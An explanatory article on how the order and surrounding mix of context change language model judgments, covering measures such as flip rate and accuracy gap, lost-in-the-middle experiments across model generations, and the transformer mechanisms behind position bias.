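# How the order and mix of context change language model judgments

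## What are order and context effects, and how are they measured?

A language model bases its answer on its context, which includes the instructions, any documents and the earlier conversation. An order effect is any change in the model's output caused by rearranging the same content. A context effect is, more broadly, a change caused by what surrounds a piece of material while the material itself stays the same. Both can occur when nobody is trying to mislead the model. For example, two people may ask the same system the same question about the same three documents and get different conclusions only because they attached the documents in a different order, and neither would notice because each sees only one answer.

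### How an order gets into the context

In an ordinary chat, software joins the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one long string and sends it to the model. The turns of the conversation have a natural chronological order, but attached files are often sorted by upload time or file name, neither of which has anything to do with the question.

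A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection for passages that match a question and has a model answer from them. It scores passages by how well they match and puts the best few into the model's context, typically with the highest score first. When neighbouring scores are very close, a slight change to the question's wording can reorder the passages without changing which ones are included.

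In a grading task, where one model assesses the work of others, the context contains the original question, marking instructions and the candidates' answers under labels such as A and B. One answer has to come first, but nothing about the answers determines which. The same is true of the options in a multiple-choice test. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, point out that in deployed systems, retrieval pipelines, tool schedulers and interfaces, rather than the end user, set the order of the input.

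### Position, neighbours and wording

An insurance claim might consist of a police report, a witness statement and a repair estimate. Position, neighbouring material and wording can each change while the facts of the claim stay the same. Position changes if the witness statement moves from the end to the front. Neighbouring material changes if the claim follows an obviously fraudulent one, and the verdict may then move away from the verdict on the fraudulent claim (contrast) or towards it (assimilation). Wording changes if the estimate reads "one in ten such repairs fails" instead of "nine in ten such repairs hold". A change in judgment from wording alone is a framing effect, which researchers have tested on moral and political questions in particular.

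Order and context effects are easy to confuse in an experiment, because moving a passage also changes its neighbours, and adding one shifts the passages after it and lengthens the context. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter can keep the items and their wording fixed and place the target in several positions, shuffling the rest around it. The effect of neighbours can be isolated by leaving the target in place and replacing the items around it.

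### Precedents in human judgment

Psychologists studied these effects in people long before language models existed. In 1962, Bennet Murdock gave 103 students lists of ten to forty common words and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order (the student count is from Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*). They did best on roughly the first four words and the last eight. Primacy is extra weight on what comes first, and recency is extra weight on what comes last. Language models have shown a similar-looking dip in performance, known as lost in the middle, when the information they need is in the middle of the context. But forgetting a word is different from giving it too little weight, which has to be studied through judgments.

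Asch (1946), in *Forming impressions of personality*, read 34 people a description of someone as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and read 24 others the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group pictured an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second pictured someone whose problems held back his abilities. Asch thought that people formed an impression from the first words and interpreted the later ones to fit it, so "impulsive" sounded like a merit in one order and a fault in the other. In another experiment, Asch kept "calm" and "strong" at the end of two lists and changed the three words before them. People offered "fearless" and "helpful" as synonyms for "strong" after "kind, wise, honest", but "ruthless" and "overbearing" after "cruel, shrewd, unscrupulous". The position of "strong" was the same in both lists, so this is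 an effect of the neighbouring words. The order effect now looks weaker than Asch's results suggest. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of replications, lists a 2018 study by Sullivan that found a small primacy effect.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) proposed a model of how such effects arise. In their belief-adjustment model a person holds a degree of belief S, between 0 and 1, and revises it item by item. In a simple version, a supporting item of strength e closes part of the distance to certainty, so S becomes S + (1 − S)e. An opposing item removes part of the belief already there, so S becomes S − Se. Start at 0.5, with one supporting and one opposing item, each of strength 0.5:

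- Support first: belief rises to 0.75, then falls to 0.375.
- Opposition first: belief falls to 0.25, then rises to 0.625.

When two items of evidence conflict, the later one has more influence (recency), because an opposing item lowers a belief more when that belief is high. If both items support the belief, order has no effect, because the distance to certainty shrinks by the same two factors in either sequence. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out this prediction for auditors, who weigh evidence one piece at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found recency when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the items differed more in value, and some of it remained even after training meant to help people understand the task. The model is also consistent with Asch's primacy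 finding, since it predicts recency when people update after every item and primacy when they give one judgment at the end of a short, simple series.

### Order invariance and four measures

Ideally, a language model would give the same output for every arrangement of the same items, a property called order invariance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, describe the input as a query plus K segments, which may be answer options or retrieved documents. A prompt function joins them in the order given by a permutation π. If x(π) is the resulting context and f(x(π)) is the model's answer, strict invariance means that f(x(π)) = f(x(π′)) for every question and every pair of permutations π and π′. Li and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the average score over a whole dataset be about the same under π and π′. Average scores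 can match even when individual answers change, so the choice of definition affects what a measurement can detect.

The accuracy gap measures order effects under the weaker definition. The experimenter puts the correct option, or the gold passage (the one that contains the answer), at each position in turn and subtracts the lowest accuracy from the highest. Li and colleagues did this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by placing the correct answer at A, then B, C and D. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for GPT-5.2.

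The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when the order changes. Measuring it doesn't require an answer key. The experimenter has to compare the content of the answers rather than their letters, because a model that replies "A" both before and after the options trade places has changed its answer. The flip rate also depends on how many orders the experimenter tries. Paruchuri and colleagues use six and count a question as flipped if any of the six answers differs, so their figures will tend to be higher than those from a single swap.

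Unlike the two numbers above, the first-position pick rate shows which position gains. A persistent lean toward one position is called position bias. In a test of social bias reported in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), Laya, a decision model that returns a probability for each option, gave option A a probability of 0.83 when A read "poor people" and 0.84 when A read "rich people". Suppose every pair of options appears in both orders. Let a be the share of questions on which the first position wins both times, and b the share on which the second does. The flip rate is a + b, and the first-position pick rate is 1/2 + (a − b)/2. If a and b are both 10%, the pick rate is 50% even though a fifth of the answers depend on order. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves a general version for any number of options, provided each option appears equally often at each position.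 The unevenness of a model's picks across positions equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness among the flipped questions alone.

Measuring shifts in a model's stated probabilities can reveal effects too small to change its answer. If a model puts the chance that a claim is valid at 0.90 in one order and 0.60 in another, its verdict stays the same, but its confidence figure is unreliable because it depends on the order. With several options, a common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all options. It ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. On three text-classification datasets, *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) measured average shifts under reordering of 0.062 to 0.168 for a model called Jev and 0.450 to 0.554 for Laya.

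A small example shows how far the measures can part. A model answers 100 two-option questions, once in each order:

| | Right in second order | Wrong in second order |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in first order** | 60 | 10 |
| **Wrong in first order** | 10 | 20 |

Accuracy is 70% in both orders, so the accuracy gap is 0. Ten answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so the flip rate is 20%. (With more than two options, the 20 questions in the last cell could include further flips from one wrong answer to another.) Ok and colleagues show that the gap can never exceed the flip rate, because only a question whose answer changes can be right in one order and wrong in the other. But the flip rate can be much larger than the gap. With 70% accuracy in each order, it could be anything from 0 to 60%, reaching 60% if the 30 errors in one order fall on entirely different questions from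 the 30 in the other.

In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), changing how a Llama model was prompted reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy across answer positions from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate barely moved, from 54.7% to 53.3%. Looking only at the standard deviation would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. The accuracy gap may be enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but a person whose application goes through the system once has more reason to care about the flip rate.

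### Comparing with identical repeats

Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Most systems choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Paruchuri and colleagues note that commercial services are not strictly deterministic even at temperature zero. If a model picks one of two options with probability p, two independent, identical requests disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. In an experiment on order, the answer to a borderline case can therefore flip half the time even if order has no effect.

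A flip rate therefore needs a baseline, measured by sending the same prompt in one fixed order as many times as there were orders. In the example above, if 18 out of 100 answers changed across identical repeats, order would account for about 2 of the 20 percentage points. If only one changed, order would account for nearly all 20.

Paruchuri and colleagues ran this control on two Gemini models at temperature zero. On a set of medical image questions, six identical requests produced a changed answer on 3% of questions for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and six different orders on 10%; for Gemini-Flash 3 the figures were 10% and 14%. With passages of medical text, the rates went from 11% to 20% and from 15% to 21%. Ok and colleagues found much less on MMLU with newer OpenAI models:

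| Model | Answers that differ between two identical requests | Answers that differ between two orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference is clearly above zero only for GPT-6 Luna. Its flip rate over four orders was 34%, but its answers also often change when the order stays the same. The two sets of results come from different tasks as well as different models, so they do not show that order effects have gone away.

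Subtracting the baseline can understate an order effect. If reordering moves the probability of an answer from 0.9 to 0.7, two requests in different orders disagree 34% of the time. Identical repeats disagree 18% of the time in the first order and 42% in the second, or 30% on average. The excess is only 4 points (the square of the 0.2 shift), although the answer's probability changed by 20 points. Using the second order alone as the baseline would even give a negative number. For noisy models, it is better to repeat every order many times and compare how often each answer comes up, or to compare probabilities directly. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* reports that stated probabilities moved by 0.016 to 0.042 on average between identical requests, less than the smallest average shift under reordering.

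### When order may legitimately matter

A judgment should be invariant to order only when the order carries no information. The order of an email thread or a patient's notes does carry information, because a later entry may correct an earlier one. Some questions also refer to position, such as one about "the second image", so shuffling the images changes the question's meaning. Paruchuri and colleagues had to remove 52 of 70 questions from one image dataset for this reason, and 5 of 200 from another. Alphabetical order, upload order, the letters on answer options and the order of two candidates in a grading task carry no such information, so a judge who learned how they came about would have no reason to change the verdict.

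Chronology is harder to handle because the time of an event and its place in the text are usually linked. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated the two by writing scenarios with conflicting reports and independently varying the time of the events and the order of the reports. They then measured how much the share of answers favouring one conclusion changed. For Qwen3.5-27B, event time changed it by 52.3 points and text order by 43.7. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 99.8 and 0.2, which suggests that a model's answers can depend on when events happened and hardly at all on where the text mentions them.

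When a search engine retrieves passages, their ranking is evidence of relevance, though often weak evidence, so a model that gives the top result a little more weight is not obviously wrong. But the ranking reflects how well a passage matches the question, not whether it is true. If the rank or date matters, the system's builder can write it next to each passage. The order then adds no information, and if shuffling the labeled passages still changes the answer more than rerunning the identical prompt does, that change is an error.

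## Do models still miss what stands in the middle of a long context?

Large models now lose only a few points of accuracy when the one passage containing the answer is in the middle of the context rather than at either end. In 2023, the loss could exceed 20 points. Larger losses still occur in small models, in some non-English tests, and in tasks that require gathering several scattered facts.

### The U-shaped curve of 2023

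Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave the effect its name. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer that annotators had marked in a Wikipedia paragraph. For each question they built a context of 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One was the gold passage. The others were distractors, namely the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The distractors stayed in order of relevance while the gold passage moved from the first place to the last, and the question came at the end. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. With 20 passages, accuracy (%) by position of the gold passage was:

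| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

Plotted against the position of the gold passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy forms a lopsided U. Without any passages, the model answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from what it had learned in training, and it did slightly worse than that when the gold passage was in tenth place. Given only the gold passage, it reached 88.3%. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of questions whose answers change, so moving the gold passage must have changed the model's answer on at least 22% of the questions.

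The often-quoted drop of more than 20 points was a bad case. Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct lost only about 4 points between their best and worst positions, and LongChat's accuracy barely recovered when the answer was at the end of the context. GPT-4, which Liu and colleagues tried on 500 of the questions, was more accurate than the other models, but its accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve. The contexts were also short by current standards, at about 2,900 tokens for twenty passages and 4,400 for thirty, or a few pages of text.

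Accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve when Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. They tested this because the original prompt called the passages search results, which a reader may reasonably expect to be listed best first. With the random order, accuracy fell slightly when the gold passage came first and rose slightly when it came later, so the expectation of a ranking explains only a small part of the curve. The distractors' resemblance to the gold passage doesn't fully explain it either. When random Wikipedia passages replaced the distractors, accuracy rose for every model but still depended on position.

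Training to follow instructions didn't create the curve either, because the version of MPT-30B without that training had a similar curve, with a gap of nearly 10 points. Model size did affect the curve's shape. The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did better only with information at the end of the context, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion did better with information at either end.

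A second task tested lookup without requiring any understanding of the text. The context was a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length. The long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position among 300 pairs, but reached 100% when the request appeared before the list as well as after it. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so a request that appears only at the end can't affect how it processes the list. The same change made very little difference to the questions about Wikipedia passages. Finding an exact match and using the right passage among plausible alternatives therefore seem to be partly separate problems, and a fix for the first may not help with the second.

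### Longer contexts and the pull of the end

Developers soon adopted a simpler test, the needle in a haystack, which hides one odd sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model to find it. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that in early tests, GPT-4 began to miss needles in contexts longer than roughly 64,000 tokens, mostly in the middle of the document, and Claude 2.1 found only 27% under similar conditions. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4.1 found the needle every time, at any position in a context of a million tokens.

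The original needle test is a poor guide to how models differ on realistic work. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task with contexts of up to 128K tokens (about 131,000), and most scored either perfectly or near zero on the needle test. At the full length, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B both found every needle, but on questions over retrieved passages, where the distractors were relevant to the question, GPT-4o scored 70.2 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.5.

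Yen and colleagues also extended the position experiment to these lengths. They put the target at six evenly spaced depths in a list of key-value pairs and in three sets of questions. The models generally did best with the most recent text and had trouble with both the middle and the earlier parts. A few, including Llama 3 models, still showed some preference for the beginning. On long inputs, however, accuracy was often better for a target in the middle than for one at the very start. The pattern was closer to a rise in accuracy towards the end than to the U shape seen at 3,000 tokens, so "lost in the middle" is a slightly misleading name for it.

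Whether a model favours the start or the end of a context depends on the model. In *Position of Uncertainty*, Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) compared two small models in English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese, placing the relevant passage first, in the middle or last among 5 to 15 passages. Qwen2.5-7B favoured late positions. They concluded that the bias came mainly from the model, with some variation between languages. Moving important documents to the front because of the 2023 results could therefore put them at the weaker end.

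### Twenty documents again, with newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the 20-document experiment with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They used 500 questions in each of four languages and placed the gold document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th in turn. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, with thinking mode off.

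| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
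| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the models still did better with the gold document at either end than in the middle, so the U-shaped curve remains but is much flatter. It is hard to say how much of the flattening reflects better models, because the newer test is easier in one respect. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, whereas the test that produced GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap used distractors chosen for their relevance. A fair comparison would test the new models with the old distractors.

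The smallest gaps may also be partly noise. If a tenth of 500 questions switched at random between right and wrong from any one position to another, the best and worst of five positions would typically differ by about 2.3 points, even for a model with no position bias. The English gaps for most of the larger models are about that size. A model with a small gap can also have a much higher flip rate.

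Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. In this table, almost all of the benefit comes from the increase from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which halves the average gap. DeepSeek-V4 has 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B but the same average gap. GPT-5.2 does better than both, especially in Arabic, but its training differs in too many ways to attribute this to its size.

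### Answer options and thinking mode

One might expect answer options to cause less trouble than documents, since they are short and stand right next to the question. In Li and colleagues' multiple-choice tests the gaps were often larger. The shape was different too: accuracy was usually highest with the correct option in first place, with no recovery at the end. Much depended on the prompt. The models either answered directly or reasoned first, and they saw either no worked examples or five. These are the English gaps, in percentage points, for six of the eight models:

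| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Adding worked examples made the bias much worse in three of these models. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples can introduce their own bias, for instance if some letters are the correct answer more often than others. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt shrank most of the gaps, but it didn't help GPT-5.2, whose gap was largest when it reasoned after seeing five examples that included reasoning.

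A model with a small gap in English could have a much larger one in another language. With the step-by-step prompt and no examples, the gap for GPT-5.2 was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. For Qwen3-32B it was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and for Qwen3-30B it was 3.4 in English and 27.5 in Japanese. DeepSeek-V4 was the exception, with no gap above 3.4 in any of the five languages tested.

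In thinking mode, a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which goes further than a step-by-step prompt. Li and colleagues tested this mode on DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. With documents, both models' accuracy became more even across positions. With answer options, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy also became more even, but DeepSeek-V4's was nearly even already and fell overall, perhaps because the model overthought easy questions. The researchers call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, which is a broad claim to base on two models from one developer.

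Their error analysis suggests why the extra reasoning helps. They scored each question from 0 to 5, with one point for each position of the gold document at which the model answered correctly. They then examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher with thinking mode on. In 25 of them, the standard mode had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting information in the documents. In another 18, it had cited supporting documents but left out the most relevant one. The remaining 22 showed no clear cause. The advantage therefore seems to come at least partly from comparing documents, which a model that answers at once has little opportunity to do.

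However, this selection counts a question as an improvement even if the standard mode got it wrong at all five positions and thinking mode got it right at all five, in which case position made no difference to either. The 65 questions therefore explain thinking mode's greater accuracy as much as its greater consistency across positions. They also exclude any questions on which thinking made the answers worse.

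### When the answer needs several facts

All the tests so far, apart from some of the tasks in *HELMET*, have a single target, but many real questions require a model to find several. To answer what researchers call a multi-hop question, such as where the director of a certain film was born, a model may have to find one passage that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. The two passages can both be near an edge or both in the middle, and they can be next to each other or far apart. With 20 places, there are 190 ways to position two passages and 4,845 ways to position four.

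Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested some of these arrangements on models of the GPT-3.5 generation. On two-hop questions from the MuSiQue dataset, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 56% with the two gold passages in 1st and 2nd place, 53% with them in 19th and 20th, and 41% with them in 10th and 11th. Moving the second passage from 11th place to 15th lowered that 41% to 38%. For this model, then, putting the passages in the middle lowered accuracy far more than separating them did. Separation had a larger effect on the smaller MPT-7B, whose accuracy on another dataset, HotpotQA, fell from 52% to 42% when the second passage moved from 2nd place to 5th. Prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason step by step raised its MuSiQue scores but left a 14-point gap between the first two places and the middle.

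In that design a passage that moves away from its partner also changes its own position. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, separated the two factors. One of their tasks gave the model a table of people, about 32,000 tokens long, and asked for every entry from a given country. There were ten such entries. In one experiment the ten stayed together and moved as a block through 16 positions from start to end. In the other they began side by side and moved apart in 15 equal steps until they were spread evenly over the whole table, with a random starting point so that position would average out. The length of the table never changed. The figures are the percentage of the ten entries that the model found:

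| Model | Block at its worst and best positions | Side by side | After one step apart | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.0 to 100 | 100 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 99.5 to 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.5 to 100 | 100 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 to 99.5 | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.5 |

The position of the block hardly mattered for the three stronger models, so a test with a single target would have shown no problem. Yet all three missed about a fifth of the entries when these were scattered. Within the Qwen2.5 family, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters removed most of the effect of position, but even the 72-billion-parameter model still showed the effect of spacing.

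For most models, most of the drop in accuracy came with the first step, which puts only about 240 tokens between neighbouring entries. Further steps, up to an even spread with gaps of about 3,600 tokens, added little. If distance itself were the obstacle, accuracy should have kept falling. More likely, copying one unbroken block is easy, while picking out ten separate items is hard at almost any spacing because the model can miss any one of them. Tian and colleagues could not explain the effect. On a code-writing task, scores moved up and down by 20 to 30% as the relevant pieces of documentation spread out, without the same clear pattern.

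These models are from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes are out of date. The difference between the two experiments still matters for interpreting newer results, because a model can pass every test with a single target and still leave out part of an answer that is spread across the context.

### What tests of the newest models vary

Laboratories now report results at up to a million tokens. One benchmark they use, GraphWalks, fills the context with a list of links between the nodes of a network. In one version the model follows links outward from a starting node, so it has to combine entries from many parts of the list, as in the scattered-facts experiments. The blog Agentpedia gives scores on this version from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The scores are F1, which penalises both missing and wrong items and has a maximum of 100. Between 256K and a million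 tokens, Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 to 79.4, and Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. In another version, where the model only has to name the nodes that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

Those figures come from tests that vary the length of the context and the difficulty of the task, but not the position of the evidence. A fall of 12 points between 256K and a million tokens could mean that Mythos 5 becomes slightly less reliable everywhere, or that it misses links in one region. A tester could tell these apart by holding the length fixed and moving the relevant links. *HELMET* does the equivalent for text, and *MMLONGBENCH* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design for models that also read images. In one of its tasks, the gold passage appears at six depths, in contexts from 8K to 128K tokens. A single score averaged over all six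 depths would still hide any difference between them.

OpenAI's reported needle test of GPT-4.1 covers every position in a million tokens, but only for one conspicuous sentence in unrelated text. Li and colleagues varied the position of the document containing the answer among other documents and included more recent models. But they used at most 20 documents, so their results don't show how the same models would treat a passage half a million tokens into the context.

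## Why does position matter to a transformer?

Position matters partly because of how the network is built and partly because of how developers train it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer processes each token using only the tokens before it. This gives the start of the context extra influence, while another part of the design gives extra influence to the last token. Both tendencies exist before training, which can strengthen, weaken or redirect them, so two models with nearly the same design can have different position biases.

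### How order enters the computation

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token, the model scores the other tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of their content. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state after the final layer, so any information it uses from the context has to reach that one hidden state.

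Attention takes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of the items in it, so attention alone couldn't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Two additions make order matter. The causal mask allows each token to draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Positional encoding gives the network information about where tokens are. In its most common form, rotary encoding, the network rotates the numbers used to compute each relevance score by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score for two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A simpler form, ALiBi, lowers the score in proportion to the distance.

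When a context contains two documents, the causal mask lets the hidden states of the second depend on the first, but not the reverse. Swapping the documents therefore changes the hidden states of both, even if the final answer stays the same. The design doesn't guarantee order invariance, so a model can only approximate it through training.

### Why masking favours early tokens

Suppose a context has three tokens, and each attends equally to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the first hidden state contains only token 1, the second is half token 1 and half token 2, and the third is one third of each token. In the second layer, the last token averages these three states. Token 1's share of that average is 1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 0.61. Token 2 gets 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.28, and token 3 gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.11. Token 1 has the largest share because it reaches the last position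 both directly and through the tokens in between.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that accumulated attention weight concentrates on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text, provided that every attention weight the mask allows is at least some positive minimum ε. After t layers, the accumulated weight of any later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C is a constant below 1. This bound shrinks exponentially with t, so in the limit all the weight is on the first token.

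A positional encoding with an ALiBi-style penalty of strength m per token of distance makes each layer, on its own, favour the nearest tokens. But as layers are added, the number of indirect routes from a distant token grows, and after t layers the accumulated weight peaks roughly t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. At the strength Wu and colleagues used in their experiments, each extra layer moves the peak about 0.8 tokens further back. Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect.

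They also trained small attention networks to look up the label of one of eight items. The correct item was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions, so the training data did not favor any position. The networks still did better with earlier items, and this difference was larger in networks with more layers.

The theory also helps explain attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of the attention in many parts of a trained network although they carry little meaning. The sink is usually the first token in the context. If a mask limits each token to a window of recent tokens, the sink stays on the first token of the whole text instead of moving to the first token of each window. If the mask gives every token access to a block of opening tokens, all the tokens in that block become sinks. In both cases, the sinks are the tokens whose information can reach every other token,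 directly or indirectly.

But a sink is a large attention weight within one layer, whereas the theorem describes influence that accumulates over many layers. In an untrained network, each token spreads its attention about evenly over the tokens before it, so sinks must form during training. A sink on the first token also differs from a preference for the first document, since the first token is often a marker or the start of the instructions.

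The theorem predicts only primacy, so it does not fully explain the curve. If nearly all influence ended up on the first token, a deep model could hardly use the rest of its context, and the curve would not recover at the end.

### How residual connections bring back the end

Two theories from 2026 solve this by including residual connections, which the theorem leaves out. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each token keeps its own content, and attention only adds to it.

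Suppose each layer in the three-token example gives half the weight to a token's existing content and half to the attention average. A quarter of the weight then skips attention in both layers and stays on token 3. Half passes through attention once, which spreads it equally over the three tokens. The last quarter passes through attention twice and is split 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, as before. The totals are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, which form a U-shape. The first two rows of this table give the two-layer results, and the other two apply the same calculation to deeper networks.

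| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 layers, half attention | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 layers, half attention | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 24 layers, 5% attention | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The U-shape disappears by four layers when attention has half the weight, but remains after 24 layers when attention contributes only 5% at each. Residual connections therefore preserve recency only if the total mixing across all layers stays small enough.

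Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. As layers are added without limit, influence collapses onto the first token if the attention shares add up to infinity, but not if their sum is finite. Any fixed share, however small, therefore leads to collapse. Real networks have a limited number of layers and a different share in each, so the researchers measured the shares in ten trained models, the largest with 176 billion parameters. From those shares, they predicted how much each position in a 256-token text influences the output, and compared the prediction with the measured influence on three collections of text.

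They measured error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half share and 0.09 with the measured shares. The half share in the worked example therefore describes real networks poorly, although it shows the mechanism. In a further test on six models, they strengthened or weakened the attention part directly, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.

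The shares came from trained models, however, so these results can't establish that the U-shape exists before training.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, tested networks with random weights. Before training, the relevance scores are close to zero, so attention is nearly uniform, as in the three-token example. For a long context and H layers of attention without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position x (0 for the start, 1 for the end) is

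(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, this value is 1 at every position, so no position has an advantage. With six layers, it is about 17 at a point 1% of the way into the text and 0.0013 at the midpoint. Residual connections make this decline less steep and add a separate spike at the last token.

To check the formula, Chowdhury built a 24-layer Qwen2 network with half a billion random weights, gave it 2,048 tokens and measured how much a tiny change to each input token changed the output. The ranking of positions by influence matched the theory almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.99). Removing rotary encoding made essentially no difference (the correlation between the two versions was also 0.99), because the numbers behind the relevance scores are random before training, and rotating a random direction produces another random direction. Two untrained GPT-2 networks, which use an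 older kind of positional encoding, also had U-shaped profiles.

Rotary encoding affects position bias in working models. Training makes the numbers used to compute attention scores far from random, and rotation then influences which tokens get high scores. Wu and colleagues found that rotary encoding shifted their trained networks towards recent items.

The untrained U-shape also differs from the accuracy curves in that its right-hand side is only the last token, which in a typical prompt belongs to the question or a formatting marker. Without that token, influence never rises towards the end, so an untrained network gives the last document no advantage over one in the middle. In the trained version of Qwen2, the extra influence had spread over roughly the last 10–15% of the tokens. An advantage for the last document therefore seems to come largely from training, even if the design provides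 a starting point.

Other theoretical work suggests that this design often produces a U-shape but doesn't have to. *Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi) proved that a simplified model has a U-shaped retrieval curve when masking is combined with an ALiBi-style penalty, so recency can come from positional encoding instead of residual connections. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) showed that neither masking nor residual connections force a U-shape by themselves. In that analysis, residual connections can carry a sensitivity to the end of the text through the layers, but something else may have to create it.

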